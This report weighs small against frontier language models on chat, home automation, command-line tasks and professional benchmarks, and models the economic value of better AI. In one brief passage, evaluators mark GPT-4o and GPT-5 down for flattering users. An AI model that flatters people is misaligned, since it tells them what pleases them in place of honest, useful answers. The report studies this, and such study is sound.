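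The study's two figures for reasoning questions are hard to reconcile. In the main comparison, small models together cover 88.3% of NaturalReasoning. In an appendix table, the share that at least one small model could solve is 63.0%, which is lower than GPT-OSS-120B's score alone. The two figures must come from different models, samples or grading. Using the lower one would reduce the overall figure from 88.7% to between 82% and 83%.

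The chat scores are more consistent but harder to interpret. GPT-5, one of the strongest models of 2025, won or tied on only 81.9% of chats, less than GPT-OSS-120B. Many of these losses probably reflect the judge's taste rather than inadequate answers, since it is implausible that GPT-5 failed nearly a fifth of ordinary chat requests. The highest score a single model can get on this test is probably in the high 80s.

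That supports the idea that small models now handle ordinary chat almost as well as large ones. But the judge may also have missed real differences. A tie can mean that both answers were good or that both contained the same mistake, and a model comparing two replies about a rash has no information about whether either patient recovered. The study names GPT-4o as the judge in one place and Qwen3-235B in another. If the judge was Qwen3-235B, it compared other models' answers with its own and may have favoured its own.

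The mix of queries doesn't match natural traffic either. Half are reasoning questions that few people would type into a chatbot, whereas people mostly ask ChatGPT for guidance, help with writing and information. This lowers the average compared with everyday chat, but other choices probably raise it. The researchers removed very long prompts and all non-English ones, and they didn't test images or multi-turn conversations. Nearly half of the chat queries also concern arts, design, sport and entertainment, where small models do well.

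For everyday requests, the most useful number in the study is therefore GPT-OSS-120B's 89% on chat. It comes from a single model that a person could install, so it doesn't assume perfect selection among models. A third model usually rated the small model's answer no worse than a strong open model's, which is a weaker result than 89% of the answers being right.

### Savings in the routing simulation

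The researchers also simulated a service that sends easy queries to small models and the rest to a large one. The simulated day had 80.2 million queries, with four small models on Macs and Qwen3-235B in a data centre.

| How well the system chooses | Energy saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 80.4% | 73.8% |
| Correctly 80% of the time | 64.3% | 59.0% |
| Correctly 60% of the time | 48.4% | 44.5% |

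With perfect routing, 80.7% of queries go to the small models. The savings in the other rows are almost exactly the savings from perfect routing multiplied by the router's accuracy. This is because the simulation sends every misrouted query to the large model, so errors reduce the savings without lowering quality.

Real routers also make the opposite mistake of sending a hard query to a small model, which answers it badly. Unless something checks the answer, the user receives it. The simulation therefore gives a fair idea of how much computing large models waste on easy queries, but it can't show how much of that a firm could save without some users noticing worse answers.

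### Home automation, call by call

Single-turn queries leave out agents, in which one request can set off many model calls. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small test on 245 multi-step tasks. GPT-OSS-120B, which had matched the closed models on chat, completed only 28% of the command-line tasks when it ran on a Mac. The test compared the same models on different hardware, so it can't show how far small models trail frontier ones, but two studies from October 2026 can.

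Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, examined Wactorz, an open-source system that lets people control a building by chat. Agent systems typically use one model for every step, chosen because it can handle the hardest step. The researchers tested nine models separately on each of five steps, using 280 cases from a real household and a real office. Gemma4 26B, the best local model overall, ran on a high-end desktop, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 ran on Anthropic's servers.

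| Step | Cases | Gemma4 26B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what kind of request it is | 36 | 91.7% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Classify a question about the building's devices or automations | 28 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Turn a command into instructions for the right devices | 116 | 94.8% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| Plan an automation | 50 | 88.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| Write the code for it | 50 | 80.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

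Coding, the last step, was the only one where the local model and the hosted models differed by a statistically significant margin. Gemma4 26B and Sonnet 5 disagreed on ten coding cases, and Sonnet 5 was right on all ten. The samples are small, so the models may also differ on the other steps. On device control, they disagreed five times and Sonnet 5 was right every time, which falls just short of significance.

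Gemma4 26B did as well as the hosted models on code that resembled ordinary Python. It did worse where Wactorz has its own rules, some of which conflict with common programming habits, even though the prompt explained the rules and gave examples. Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap hosted model, had much less trouble with them. The coding step therefore seems to need a model that can follow unfamiliar rules closely, but not necessarily a frontier model.

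Average scores hide how smaller local models failed. In 39 of the device-control cases, the user asked for something the building didn't have, and the right response was to do nothing. Gemma4 E2B acted anyway in 87.2% of these cases, usually by operating some other device. Qwen3.5 0.8B never made this mistake, but only because it returned an empty list of actions for every request, even those it should have carried out. Someone who connects a model to a door lock needs to know how often it acts when it shouldn't and how often it fails to act when it should.

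Device control accounted for 81% of spending on hosted models because its prompt lists every device in the building and averages 28,000 tokens. It wasn't the hardest step, though, and several local models handled it well. Keeping only planning and coding on Sonnet 5 cut the bill from $12.13 to $2.15 and lowered accuracy across the 280 cases from 95.4% to 93.9%.

The researchers then tested the arrangement in a working installation, where a person judged whether each request had the intended effect. They excluded three cases that failed for reasons unrelated to the models. The system succeeded on 39 of the remaining 43 when Sonnet 5 handled every step. It also succeeded on 39 when Sonnet 5 handled only planning and coding, at 28% of the cost, and on 35 when everything ran locally. The stronger model made a few mistakes of its own. When asked to turn off the living-room lights in two minutes,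 the all-Sonnet system treated the request as conversation and did nothing, while both cheaper arrangements carried it out.

The trial was small, and its only judge knew which arrangement was running, so it can't rule out a difference of a few percentage points. But it does show that a single request can contain some steps that are well within models' abilities and one that isn't.

### Small models at the command line

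*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) covers harder tasks, in which a model types commands into a computer to configure a system, repair software or process data. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, the best frontier systems complete 87.4% of tasks and the strongest small models complete 28.8%, a wider gap than any in the chat results.

The researchers compared two models with 9 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they treat as part of the frontier. Each model tried each task 32 times. On TBLite, an easier set of 100 tasks, Tmax-9B succeeded on 55.1% of single attempts and GLM-5.2 on 72.8%. But Tmax-9B solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 92.0% for GLM-5.2. Much of the small model's deficit was therefore due to unreliability rather than a complete inability to do the work. Repetition helped less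 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Tmax-9B did about as well with 32 attempts as GLM-5.2 did with one.

Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked. The researchers gave every model the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and asked each model to pick the one most likely to have succeeded.

| Who picks from the 32 attempts (TBLite) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 42.0% |
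| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% |
| A perfect judge | 85.0% |

These results give some idea of how much perfect selection raises scores. Qwen3.5-9B produced a working solution to 85% of the tasks, but its score fell 31 points when it had to identify that solution itself. GLM-5.2 was better at choosing, but still recovered only about half of the possible gain. *Intelligence per Watt* selects among models instead of attempts, but its selection also relies on information that nobody has when making the choice.

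Small models were also poor at predicting their own success before they started. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 overestimated its chances by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On one Terminal-Bench task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success and then failed all 32 attempts. A harness that relies on a small model's own prediction to decide whether to call a larger one would often make the wrong choice.

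The researchers found the same main types of failure in all three models. The models repeated steps, ignored parts of the instructions and checked their work badly. The small models made these errors more often. Such errors do more damage in a long task than in a short chat, which has fewer steps to get wrong.

### GDPval and professional documents

Even the strongest models fall short on some requests. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, and experts compare the model's finished document with one made by a human professional.

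In September 2025, experts compared the output of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, with professionals' work on 220 tasks, without knowing which was which. They rated the model's output as good or better on 47.6% of the tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Three months later, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, according to Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025).

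Like the chat scores in *Intelligence per Watt*, these percentages count ties as well as wins. They measure which document an expert prefers, and an expert can prefer a document that still needs an hour of correction or reject one that was good enough to use. So a score of 70.9% doesn't mean that a firm could hand over 70.9% of the work in these occupations to a model.

New frontier models also don't always do better than older ones on this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing company, runs its own version of GDPval and scores models with Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that means evaluators would prefer the newer model's work about 44% of the time. GPT-6 Astra may have stopped too early, since it averaged 24 turns per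 task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

Artificial Analysis also tested models on questions about professional documents. GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's 27%. Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The document test is strict, because one missed detail fails the whole attempt, but many professional readers are equally strict. For example, a lease summary that omits the break clause is not much use to a tenant.

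### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is a more demanding test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay in 23 fields, including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Three evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

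When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects. Its earlier score of 16.1% covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The Scale Labs leaderboard doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current score may well be higher.

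Better models account for only part of the rise. For the newer tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. It also raised the spending limit per project from $30 to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5.

The early agents failed mainly because their work looked amateurish (45.6% of failures) or was incomplete (35.7%). Other failures included files that wouldn't open and a house whose design changed between views. The agents did best at sound effects, logos and advertisements, reports and data retrieval. Newer agents produce more convincing work, but it can still be wrong. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier ones, but the prongs holding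 the stone weren't up to professional standard. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was meant to show was crude and malformed.

The bathroom picture shows why automatic grading is risky. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older agents matched those of human evaluators. It then rated GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, when people had accepted 6.3% of its projects, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, when people had accepted 8.3%. The judge ranked the models roughly correctly but greatly overrated the new ones. This is a reason to trust the rankings in *Intelligence per Watt* more than the exact scores, although its chat scores aren't necessarily off by a factor of two or three, since a short chat reply is much easier to judge than a 3D model.

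The agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly for projects that would take a person longer. Current models can't reliably transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but in minutes they can finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. An architect or a sound engineer therefore can't use METR's time horizons, which are mostly about software, to decide which jobs to hand over.

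### Why the two professional benchmarks disagree

Scores of 71% on GDPval and 16% on the Remote Labor Index are compatible because the tests measure different work. GDPval's tasks come from a wide range of office occupations, and a model succeeds if experts rate its version as good as or better than a human professional's. The Remote Labor Index has a large share of visual and technical design, and a project often requires several files that are consistent with one another. A model needs a drawing program to produce a dimensioned floor plan, but not to write a good report.

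Neither test includes much of the work that surrounds a task in an actual job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both for Epoch AI, along with a third benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect real usefulness to rise with scores, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do the whole job. The Remote Labor Index, for example, excludes projects that require talking to the client, although finding out what the client wants takes a good part of the effort in many kinds of freelance work.

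Most benchmarks for agents are further from ordinary work than these two. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto 1,016 US occupations. It starts from the premise that developers keep making benchmarks harder without knowing whether the added difficulty reflects people's jobs. The mapping takes some interpretation because a benchmark usually gives the goal of a task but not the activities needed to reach it. The researchers recommend benchmarks that cover a wider range of fields and skills, use more realistic and complex tasks, and show in their grading which part of a task went wrong.

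Economic value may also be the wrong basis for choosing tasks. *JobBench* (2026) criticises GDPval and the Remote Labor Index for selecting tasks this way, because it frames the question as one of replacing people. It instead tests the workflows that experts say they most want to delegate. The two approaches could give quite different results. Scientists rate ideas and hypotheses as very important but seldom ask Claude for them. An architect may be happy to keep the design work and delegate the permit forms, so a model that can complete the forms would be useful to that architect even if it scored zero on floor plans.

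### Requests inside, near and beyond the frontier

Each row below compares a small model with a frontier model on the same kind of request. The tests differ too much for scores to be compared across rows.

| Request | Small model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message, compared with an open model's answer | 89% | 82–90% |
| Home automation, all steps except code | 93% | 94% |
| Code for home automation | 80% | 100% |
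| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 29% | 87% |
| Complete freelance project | Not tested | 16% |

Explanations, everyday advice, short pieces of writing, edits and simple classification are well within what models can do. So are commands that require a choice from a known list, provided the model isn't too small. These make up most of what people type into a chat window, so most everyday requests no longer need the strongest model. A wrong answer to some of them can still do great harm, and none of these tests weights errors by the harm they cause.

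It is less clear how small a model can be. Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, argue that models with around 4 billion parameters are already good enough for most personal-agent tasks, including scheduling, calling tools and writing structured summaries. They concede that small models still lag in open-ended science, vaguely specified programming and tasks that require deep world knowledge. Their article is a position paper without new experiments, and the home-automation results count against its more optimistic claims. Qwen3.5 4B did nothing on 73% of the device commands it should have carried out, while Gemma4 12B got 96% of all device-control cases right. For now, the safer conclusion is that a model somewhat larger than the smallest ones can do this work, and that buyers should test the specific model first.

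Programming with unfamiliar tools, technical calculations, long command-line tasks and self-contained professional documents are close to the limit of what models can do. Frontier models often succeed at these tasks and small models fail much more often, so the choice of model makes a visible difference. People still have to check the results, because even a model that matches or beats a professional 71% of the time does worse in the remaining 29% of cases.

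Current models can't do most complete projects that combine several kinds of file, need professional design software or have to look right to a client. METR and Epoch AI's staff found that they also fall short on much loosely defined work. These benchmarks provide no evidence about whether models can do jobs that depend on talking to clients or on results that take months to appear.

Useful clues to which group a request belongs to are whether it includes everything the model needs, how many steps have to go right, and whether someone can easily check the result. These are better clues than the request's subject or the hours it would take a person, neither of which reliably shows the group. A firm that wants to know which group its own requests belong to could run a hundred of them through a small model and a frontier model, and have the people who normally do the work grade the answers without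 knowing which model wrote them.

The limits of what models can do also shift, though perhaps less suddenly than news of each new model suggests. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found that performance mostly improved gradually and across many tasks at once, with little sign of abrupt jumps confined to a few. Their sample includes only tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so it can't show whether the same is true of floor plans and animation, where the best score rose sixfold in nine months.

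## Why a better top model may change routine work little

What a new frontier model is worth to a firm depends on how many of its requests are easy or hard, how often the old and new models succeed at each kind, and how much a success is worth. If the firm sorts its requests into bands of difficulty, it can multiply these three things within each band and add up the results:

Total value = sum over bands of (share of requests) × (chance of success) × (value of a success)

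The numbers in this example are invented. The easy band might include recipes, emails and lookups. The middle band might be standalone professional documents, and the hard band might be whole projects that the old model usually got wrong.

| Band | Share of requests | Old model succeeds | New model succeeds | Value of one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 97% | 98% | 1 |
| Middle | 20% | 80% | 88% | 5 |
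| Hard | 5% | 20% | 60% | 40 |

The new model succeeds on 94.1% of all requests, compared with 89.75% for the old one. Many users wouldn't notice the difference, which is about four more good answers in every hundred. But the total value of 100 requests rises 46%, from 192.75 units to 281.5. The hard band accounts for 80 of the extra 88.75 units, although it contains only one request in twenty.

People who disagree about whether a new model matters may therefore agree about what it can do and differ mainly over how much weight to give each kind of request. If successes are worth 1, 2 and 4 units instead of 1, 5 and 40, the same improvement adds only 11%. If the original values stand but hard requests make up 1% of the total, with the other four percentage points moved to the easy band, it adds 15%. Someone who sends only easy requests gains about 1%.

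Usage records give a rough idea of the shares, and tests on real requests give a rough idea of the success rates. The values are much harder to find, and Anthropic's wage-based estimates are only a rough substitute.

The formula also gives a failure a value of zero, when in practice the value is negative. Suppose each failed attempt at a hard project wastes staff time worth 10 units. With the old model, five attempts bring one success worth 40 units and four failures that lose 40, so the firm gains nothing by trying. With the new model, five attempts bring three successes and two failures, for a net gain of 100 units. In the easy band, raising the success rate from 97% to 98% removes a third of the failures. That matters for questions about drug doses, but hardly at all for requests where a wrong answer does little harm.

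### Overshooting

Chris Selland's *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?* (Christensen Institute, November 2026) describes how what Christensen called overshooting usually happens. Market leaders add power and features for their most demanding customers until the product is more capable, complex and expensive than everyday use requires. New companies then sell simpler or cheaper versions that the leaders dismiss as inferior. These versions improve quickly in cost, speed and independence from the supplier, and take over much of the ordinary business.

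Selland also cites a model he built to forecast the football World Cup, which needed only a lightweight design, well short of a frontier model. One forecasting project can't establish a pattern, and it is separate from the evidence on what buyers pay for.

Overshooting occurs only if a cheaper product is good enough, customers give up something for performance they don't need, and their needs grow more slowly than the product improves. Small models are already close to good enough for chat. A firm that pays by the token pays for the extra performance. It is less clear that someone on a flat subscription gives up anything, because they get the stronger model for the same monthly fee, though perhaps with a longer wait.

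Slow growth in customers' needs is the most doubtful of these conditions for AI, partly because people use one model for such different purposes. An accountant may use it to reword an email and to reconcile two years of ledgers. The model is more capable than the email requires, but it may well fail on the ledgers. It therefore makes more sense to judge overshoot by request than by customer.

### Blind comparisons of newer and older models

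If better models made no difference to ordinary requests, people comparing answers without knowing which model wrote them would favor each model about equally often. The largest source of such comparisons is Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a public website where visitors type a prompt, read two anonymous answers, and vote for one, a tie, or "both are bad".

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024, keeping only pairs in which neither model had changed over time. About 36% of votes favoured neither answer. Where the two models differed noticeably in overall rating, the stronger one won two-thirds of the votes that picked a winner, so visitors could tell the difference on average but still often chose the weaker model.

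Progress over a longer period was easier to see. By the ratings, a typical model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. But two models 20 points apart on the site's rating scale would split the votes about 53 to 47, a difference no individual user could detect from a week of prompts.

In *GPT-5*, a 2025 review of the model, Wildeford argued that the best models had become too good for typical users' prompts to tell them apart, and compared Arena's voters to people who can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one. This is plausible for two leading models released a month apart, but less convincing as a claim about progress in general, because the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not trend downward during 2024.

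Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, found from later Arena votes that people tended to prefer newer models, larger models and those with higher benchmark scores. After weighting the prompts to resemble real ChatGPT use, Caoui estimated that the models released between July 2024 and July 2025 increased the value users got by 38% if they pick the best model for every prompt, and by 54% if they stay with one company. That is $37 to $53 a month per user, though the dollar figures depend on a survey estimate that AI was worth $98 a month to the average American user in 2024.

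Caoui measures model intelligence by benchmark scores, reasoning ability and the amount of text a model can read at once. Intelligence accounted for 61% of the gain overall and 71% for coding. Tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44% to 47% of the gain for practical guidance, the most common kind of ChatGPT request. Intelligence accounted for the remaining more than half, so smarter models did improve everyday advice over that year, at least in voters' judgment.

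Voters were less likely to favour models with high coding scores when the prompt was for writing, casual conversation or information. They also liked reasoning models somewhat less than other models with the same benchmark scores, which Caoui attributes to the wait for a response. A company that improves its model mainly at code could therefore please programmers but leave other users slightly worse off.

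When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, for example, many users complained that it was colder. Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations to AI developers, had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations with both models without knowing which was which. The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and rated the other 9% as ties. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in eight if evaluators had no preference, though Surge AI calls the preference for GPT-4o clear.

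The prompts were about personal problems, venting and casual chat, and Surge AI deliberately left out science and advanced reasoning. The evaluators marked GPT-4o down for flattery in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%, though some liked the flattery. One evaluator wanted practical advice about dating and preferred GPT-5, while another felt GPT-4o had understood the vulnerability behind the question. People who posted their results from a public blind-test website leaned slightly towards GPT-5, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*. Their results are weak evidence because they chose whether to post, but together the two tests suggest that the models are nearly tied on everyday conversation. The tests don't show how the models compare on the harder work at which GPT-5 was meant to be better.

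All these comparisons predate the models of 2026. They also record which answer people liked at first reading, before they could know whether it would hold up, for example whether the tax office would accept a tax answer.

### Rising standards

Chen and colleagues also found that voters were more likely to reject both answers when the same two unchanged models were compared again later, which counts against the overshooting argument. The share of "both are bad" votes for a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that were compared frequently in both years, and their combined share went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

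Harder questions don't seem to explain the trend. It was almost as strong after Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, subject and seven measures of difficulty, and the share rose by 1.30 points a month even on easy English prompts with a single reply. New voters don't fully explain it either, because the same voters became harsher over time. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been. Seeing a strong model in the previous round made no difference, so people's standards seem to rise slowly as they get used to better AI.

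The records contain no prompt text, so some of the change could still come from prompts that were harder in ways the measures missed. The researchers also identify voters by internet address, which several people may share. Visitors to a site for comparing models probably care more about AI than most users do.

The 97% success rate in the easy band therefore reflects only today's standard. A firm that keeps the same model may find its staff less satisfied in a year, even though the answers haven't changed. For the same reason, a better model may not make people any happier. Across all votes on the site, "both are bad" received 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the models had improved greatly. Standards rose about as fast as the product, whereas overshooting requires the product to improve faster.

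### The hours that AI doesn't touch

A model can give much better answers and still leave a job taking nearly as long as before, because most jobs include work that the model doesn't do. Computer engineers call the underlying arithmetic Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction f of a job's hours by a factor s, then:

Speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

A worker with a 40-hour week might spend 12 hours, or 30%, on tasks AI can help with and the other 28 on meetings, phone calls and site visits.

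| Speed-up on the 12 hours | Length of the week's work | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | 1 |
| Twofold | 34 hours | 1.18 |
| Tenfold | 29.2 hours | 1.37 |
| Unlimited | 28 hours | 1.43 |

The first doubling saves six hours. Going from a tenfold speed-up to an infinitely fast model saves only another 72 minutes.

An experiment in Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how the person using a model can limit the results. Merali gave each of more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. Their tasks, such as revising a report or analysing a test, took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable piece of work and another $15 if an expert graded it at least 5 out of 7.

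Having access to any of the models made far more difference than having the latest one. Access to any model raised basic earnings per minute by 81%. Using a model a year newer cut task time by a further 8%, or about two minutes.

On analytical and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 out of 7 for quality, and people with AI averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. Yet the models' unedited answers improved steadily with the amount of computing used to train them, and the best averaged more than 6. People improved the drafts they got from weak models but made those from the strongest models worse.

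This is good evidence that a stronger model can be wasted on a user who doesn't know when to leave its answer alone, but it doesn't show that the waste is permanent. Merali tested people in a plain chat window, with little access to tools, on tasks of an hour or less. A firm that let the model write the report and asked staff only to check the facts might have kept much of the extra quality. And if task times kept falling by 8% a year, a task would take about two-thirds as long after five years.

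### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole industries. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of tasks that are all essential. Total output Y depends on the output of each task, Yᵢ:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The parameter σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks are "weak links". For example, with σ at 0.5 and two tasks that each produce 2 units, the formula gives a total of 1. If a machine makes the first task's output infinite, the total rises only to 2, because the second task still limits it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

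When Jones and Tonetti project this model forward, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the general pattern of past automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, offer a simpler calculation for the next few years. The gain in productivity is roughly labour's share of income, times the share of tasks that AI affects, times how often people use it on those tasks, times the saving each time. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30% of tasks, does 40% of the work on them and cuts the cost of that work by about 36% (0.45 on the logarithmic scale they use):

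0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

A large saving on individual tasks therefore raises productivity by only about 3%. In this approximation, a model that doubled the saving would raise productivity no more than doubling how often people use the existing one.

### What the bottleneck arithmetic leaves out

Under Amdahl's law, further speeding up the same 30% of a job soon saves little additional time. But a stronger model may also do work that the old one couldn't. If AI could help with 60% of the hours instead of 30%, doubling the speed of that work would make the whole job 1.43 times faster, the same gain as doing the original 30% instantly.

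The history of automation fits this. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks they had automated by 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 wouldn't have happened. Machines kept improving at those tasks, but most of the gain came from automating new ones. The figure is uncertain because they used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate when each task was automated, a method they call "heroic".

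The bottleneck argument is therefore strong when a new model does familiar tasks better, but weak when the model removes a bottleneck. People who expect fast growth mostly think the remaining bottlenecks will soon disappear. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because Bayesian Investor expects automation much earlier. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also attributes the disagreement between the two camps largely to how seriously they take bottlenecks. Neither camp can settle the disagreement by looking at how models handle today's routine requests.

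*O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, considers work in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the rest, so one bad part can ruin the whole. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the time saved on the others and may do them better.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a job has five tasks, each done to a quality of 0.9, and that overall quality is the product of the five, or 0.59. If AI does one task perfectly, overall quality rises to 0.66. If the worker also uses the saved time to raise the other four tasks to 0.95, it reaches 0.81. Most of the gain comes from the worker's improvement on those four tasks, which a calculation of hours saved would miss.

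### Reliability over many steps

For a single question, 98% and 99% reliability look almost identical. The difference grows much larger when a task has many steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing 50 steps | Steps before success falls to 50% |
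|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | about 34 |
| 99% | 61% | about 69 |
| 99.8% | 90% | about 346 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives a formula for the last column. A model that gets each step right with probability p can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with an overall success probability of s, where ln is the natural logarithm. At high reliability, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish. Time horizons can therefore keep doubling even when progress on short questions looks slow.

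The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. To see what happens in practice, the researchers designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words with a number for each. On every turn, a model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total.

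All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones that had started just as well, so a one-step test would not have shown the larger models' advantage.

The models also became less accurate as they went on, partly because they could see their earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a model's history, it made more errors afterwards. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4.

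Newer models still lose accuracy on long tasks of other kinds. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D worlds in which one moving part sets off the next. On one set of these tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra lost less accuracy when it ran in OpenAI's Codex software. The test is narrow and unusual, but it is a reason not to treat the table as a forecast for any particular job.

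Errors that someone can catch and repair do less damage than the formula suggests. If a checking program finds and fixes half of a model's mistakes, a model that is 98% reliable performs like one that is 99% reliable. On long tasks, better checks may therefore help a buyer as much as a better model would.

Occasional errors matter more in routine office work than in a request for a recipe, because office work often consists of many easy steps in sequence. To process a supplier's invoice, someone has to read it, find the order, compare each line, query any differences, enter the payment and file the record. A small model might do any one of these well. Whether a firm can hand over the whole sequence depends on how rarely the model makes mistakes and how serious a mistake would be. A 90% chance of finishing 50 steps correctly would be excellent for sorting old files but unacceptable for paying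 suppliers.

### Small improvements that suddenly matter

A firm may see no benefit from several better models in a row before the next one changes how it works. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, explain this by modeling work as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, have AI do it and check the result, or let AI do several steps in a row and check only the last. Letting AI do more steps in a row reduces checking but makes an error more likely.

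A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. A job has three steps, each taking 15 minutes by hand. Checking the AI's work takes 10 minutes, however many steps it covers, and if the work is wrong, the AI tries again. The example doesn't count the AI's time.

| Chance AI gets each step right | Best arrangement | Worker's average time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Do everything by hand | 45 minutes |
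| 50% | Do everything by hand | 45 minutes |
| 70% | AI does all three, with one check | 29 minutes |
| 90% | AI does all three, with one check | 14 minutes |
| 99% | AI does all three, with one check | 10 minutes |

The improvement from 30% to 50% doesn't help this worker, because using AI is still slower than doing the job by hand. The improvement from 50% to 70% saves 16 minutes and changes the job from doing the work to checking it. Above 90%, better models again save little, because checking takes up most of the remaining time. The same firm can therefore gain almost nothing or a great deal from a new model, depending on how well its old model performed.

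This is compatible with the finding of Mertens and colleagues that models improve gradually across many tasks, because the best way to use a model can change suddenly even when its ability rises gradually.

The weak point is Demirer and colleagues' assumption that checking a report takes no more effort when AI has also done the analysis behind it. A manager who reads only the finished report could easily miss that the AI used last year's sales figures. If longer sequences of AI work need longer checks, firms will need more reliable models before the change is worthwhile.

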